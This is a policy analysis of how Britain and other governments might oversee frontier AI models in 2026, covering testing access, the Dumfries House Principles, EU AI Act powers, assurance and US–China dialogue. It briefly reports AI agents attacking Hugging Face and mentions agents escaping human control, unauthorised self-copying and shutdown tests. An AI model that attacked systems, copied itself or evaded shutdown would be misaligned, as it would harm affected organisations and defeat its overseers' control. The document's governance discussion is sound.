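Burnham told the committee that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI law. By early December the government had not introduced a bill to give the institute legal powers, or set a date for one. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham saw the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a way to add some requirements but admitted that it did not fully deal with AI. The amendment tabled in October covers the government's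 own powers to gather information and does not change the institute's status.

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to risk. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. In a published letter, another parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The campaign group ControlAI points out that the government had already promised to make the institute a statutory body.

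Ministers may simply disagree. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to settle how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. But there is also a reasonable case for Burnham's order of events. Developers would find it harder to avoid a rule by leaving one country if many countries shared it, and Britain is a small part of the world market. However, every government may wait for the others, and Britain cannot easily ask them to accept duties that it has not imposed on its own market.

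### The Buckingham Palace reception

On 4 December King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a Buckingham Palace reception. He had started the work in September at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) described his plan to bring together about 30 AI leaders there and listen to them. Burnham attended the reception, as did executives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

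Adevărul's *Regele Charles a reunit șefii OpenAI, Google și Nvidia* lists the ten principles, which are short and general. They include caution at the frontier of AI, human responsibility for decisions with the most serious consequences, systems that are safe, honest and transparent by design, and a fair division of benefits and costs. According to one line, developers and the organisations using their systems "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which could matter in a dispute over who pays for damage.

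The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that helped to run the discussions, said the principles did not prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They contain less than the G7 code, which lists actions, and companies have no questionnaire to fill in. The September meeting in Scotland may have achieved more than the principles themselves, if Narayan was right that it helped to restore the institute's access. In that case, access to some of the world's most powerful models depended partly on personal contact at that meeting.

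### Extending tests and principles to more countries

Governments, campaigners and researchers draw different lessons from these events. Britain's approach is to share its institute's existing work with more countries. Peter Kyle told UK Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would share its research with allies, and AISI has since announced a partnership with Australia (May 2026) and a joint statement with Germany (June 2026). Canada had agreed a partnership a year earlier, at a G7 summit. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) complained that the summit otherwise concentrated on growth and barely discussed the leading models.

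The best argument for this approach is that it needs no treaty, since any country can use the UK institute's free software to test open models. A government with its own testers can also check a developer's claims rather than trusting them. If countries use the same principles, a developer faces one set of expectations instead of dozens.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for scientific assessment, since experience with climate change suggests that governments need a shared understanding of the facts before they can act together. It also concludes that no single institution could lead the work. AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national rivalries.

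However, training more testers does not give them access to closed models. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and still lost access when the White House objected, so a newer institute would probably fare worse.

### Binding duties on the European pattern

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission suspects a Europe-wide risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's software interface or the source code. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking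 the main duties.

This removes the British institute's weakness, because a refusal has consequences. Supporters also argue that a law protects careful companies from careless rivals, since all of them must bear the cost. Amodei's November proposals for legislation included compulsory subjects such as risk assessment, auditing and independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of development. ControlAI wants Britain to go much further by licensing developers above certain thresholds and banning abilities such as unauthorised self-copying.

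The European Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old in December 2026, and models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law also applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so the Commission probably has little basis to act against a company that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A developer that dislikes the rules can launch later in Europe or not at all.

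### Leaving control with the developer's home country

American officials defended the September request by saying that the companies were American, but there are stronger arguments for their position. A home government can compel its companies, protect the models with its own security services and prosecute anyone who steals them. It can also limit how many people see a dangerous ability before defenders have repaired the flaws it could exploit. If twenty governments each insisted on testing a model first, the developer would face a long queue and a greater risk of leaks. Governments at Bletchley Park had already accepted that each had a particular role in overseeing models developed in its own country.

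An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), describes what serious home-country control might look like. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. They would have six months to publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

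The United States had nothing like this in late 2026, and its own testing centre was short of money and no longer published its evaluations. People in other countries who would suffer from a failure had no vote on how carefully Washington tested. Home-country control can work for them only if the home country tests well and passes on warnings promptly, and in September Washington chose to delay.

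### A wider body that includes China

Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and any agreement without China would not cover them. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that interest in a single institution had faded within a year because the problems were too varied and the politics too difficult. It expected several overlapping institutions instead, each dealing with particular uses or effects of AI. On this view, China could join some and not others.

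There is some interest in China. Senior Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, were among more than 200 people who called in September 2025 for international "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The UN had recently announced a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, the appeal was unlikely to produce rules, largely because of American opposition. The appeal also did not specify the red lines, which made it easier to sign but leaves the hardest negotiation still to do.

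The two governments have since begun to talk directly. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the second the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They planned another exchange by November. British officials learned that same week that they had to wait for American models. Washington could consistently make Britain wait while opening a channel with Beijing, because warning another government about an accident requires far less trust than giving it a model.

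### An institute that supports independent assurance

Assurance means an outsider checks a company's claims against a standard and reports whether they hold, as an auditor does with a company's accounts. Under this proposal, the UK institute would spend less effort testing each new model itself. It would write test methods, train private evaluators and check samples of their work.

If a developer claimed that its staff could shut down any research agent within a minute, an evaluator inside the company could start a harmless agent without warning, time the response, and repeat the test at night. The institute would have designed the test and could inspect the records. Such checks suit the problem de Zoete and Burnikell described because they cover models that a company uses only internally. They also fit Burnham's third guardrail. Developers have partly accepted the idea. Amodei offered permanent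 access to outside evaluators in September, and six companies promised the White House that they would have external auditors.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 despite clean audits, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI assurance market would need something similar, and the institute could do this only if it could see the evaluators' evidence. Without legal powers, it would again depend on permission to see it. The institute would also need to keep testing models itself, because staff who stop testing will find it harder to recognise other people's poor tests.

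### Who can secure access

Nearly all sides want more testing by outsiders and faster incident reports, but they differ over who can get access to a model.

Governments with legal power over a developer or its market seem to have the most control over access to models for testing. A White House request interrupted British testing. The European Commission now has a legal right of access, though it mainly applies to models on sale in the EU. Since 2023, China has required some public AI services to pass security assessments. Britain regained early access through lobbying, and most other countries can test only open models.

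Britain has some bargaining power. Its testers have skills that developers value, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October that Britain was the nation best placed to lead on global regulation. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, argued that Britain could gain more by building on open models and greatly expanding its data centres. That would take years and would not give the institute a right to see anyone else's closed model.

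The next useful evidence will come from the European Commission. If it demands access to a major American model and the developer complies without leaving the European market, the case for binding duties will be much stronger. If the developer withdraws the model, or the US government intervenes, supporters of home-country control will have a good example.

### Whether voluntary compliance survives competition

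Those who favour common principles assume that companies will keep promises that go against their commercial interests, and there is some evidence for this. On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Six weeks is almost as long as the gap between major releases, so the delay probably hurt the company commercially. Several developers have also given government testers unreleased models, though no law required it.

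But these examples come from the companies that were already most willing. Participation in the G7's reporting framework has been patchy. In 2025 Meta refused to sign even the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply with a binding law, and xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

Voluntary measures therefore seem to work best when they demand little of a company or when the company already believes in them. There is not yet evidence of what happens to a developer that loses customers for a year because of its caution. Anthropic's delay is too short and too recent to show this. A law would solve the problem within one market, but companies there would still compete with developers elsewhere, so supporters of binding duties also need other countries to adopt them.

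### Whether rivals can trust shared tests

The Network's joint exercises have shown that friendly governments can, with effort, agree on methods. China has not taken part, so the exercises are little evidence of how rivals would behave.

American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured explosions to compare their ways of estimating the size of a blast. This helped both governments in 1990 to ratify a treaty limiting the size of tests. Neither side had to reveal how its weapons worked, because instruments could measure the explosions from outside.

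Testers usually have to run an AI model, often with its safeguards off, so they learn how it could help an attacker. Good test questions about weapons would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. If the White House hesitated to let British officials examine Mythos 5.1, it is very unlikely to let Chinese ones do so. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to refuse American testers, particularly since the American centre's instructions include securing American dominance of AI standards.

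Some forms of cooperation avoid this difficulty. Both countries could run public tests on open models and compare their methods, as the members of the Network did. They could exchange warnings about agents that escape human control without revealing how they built the agents. Agreeing on a limit for closed models would be much harder, because each side would want proof that the other was obeying it. IAEA inspectors can count nuclear material, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives without removing the original.
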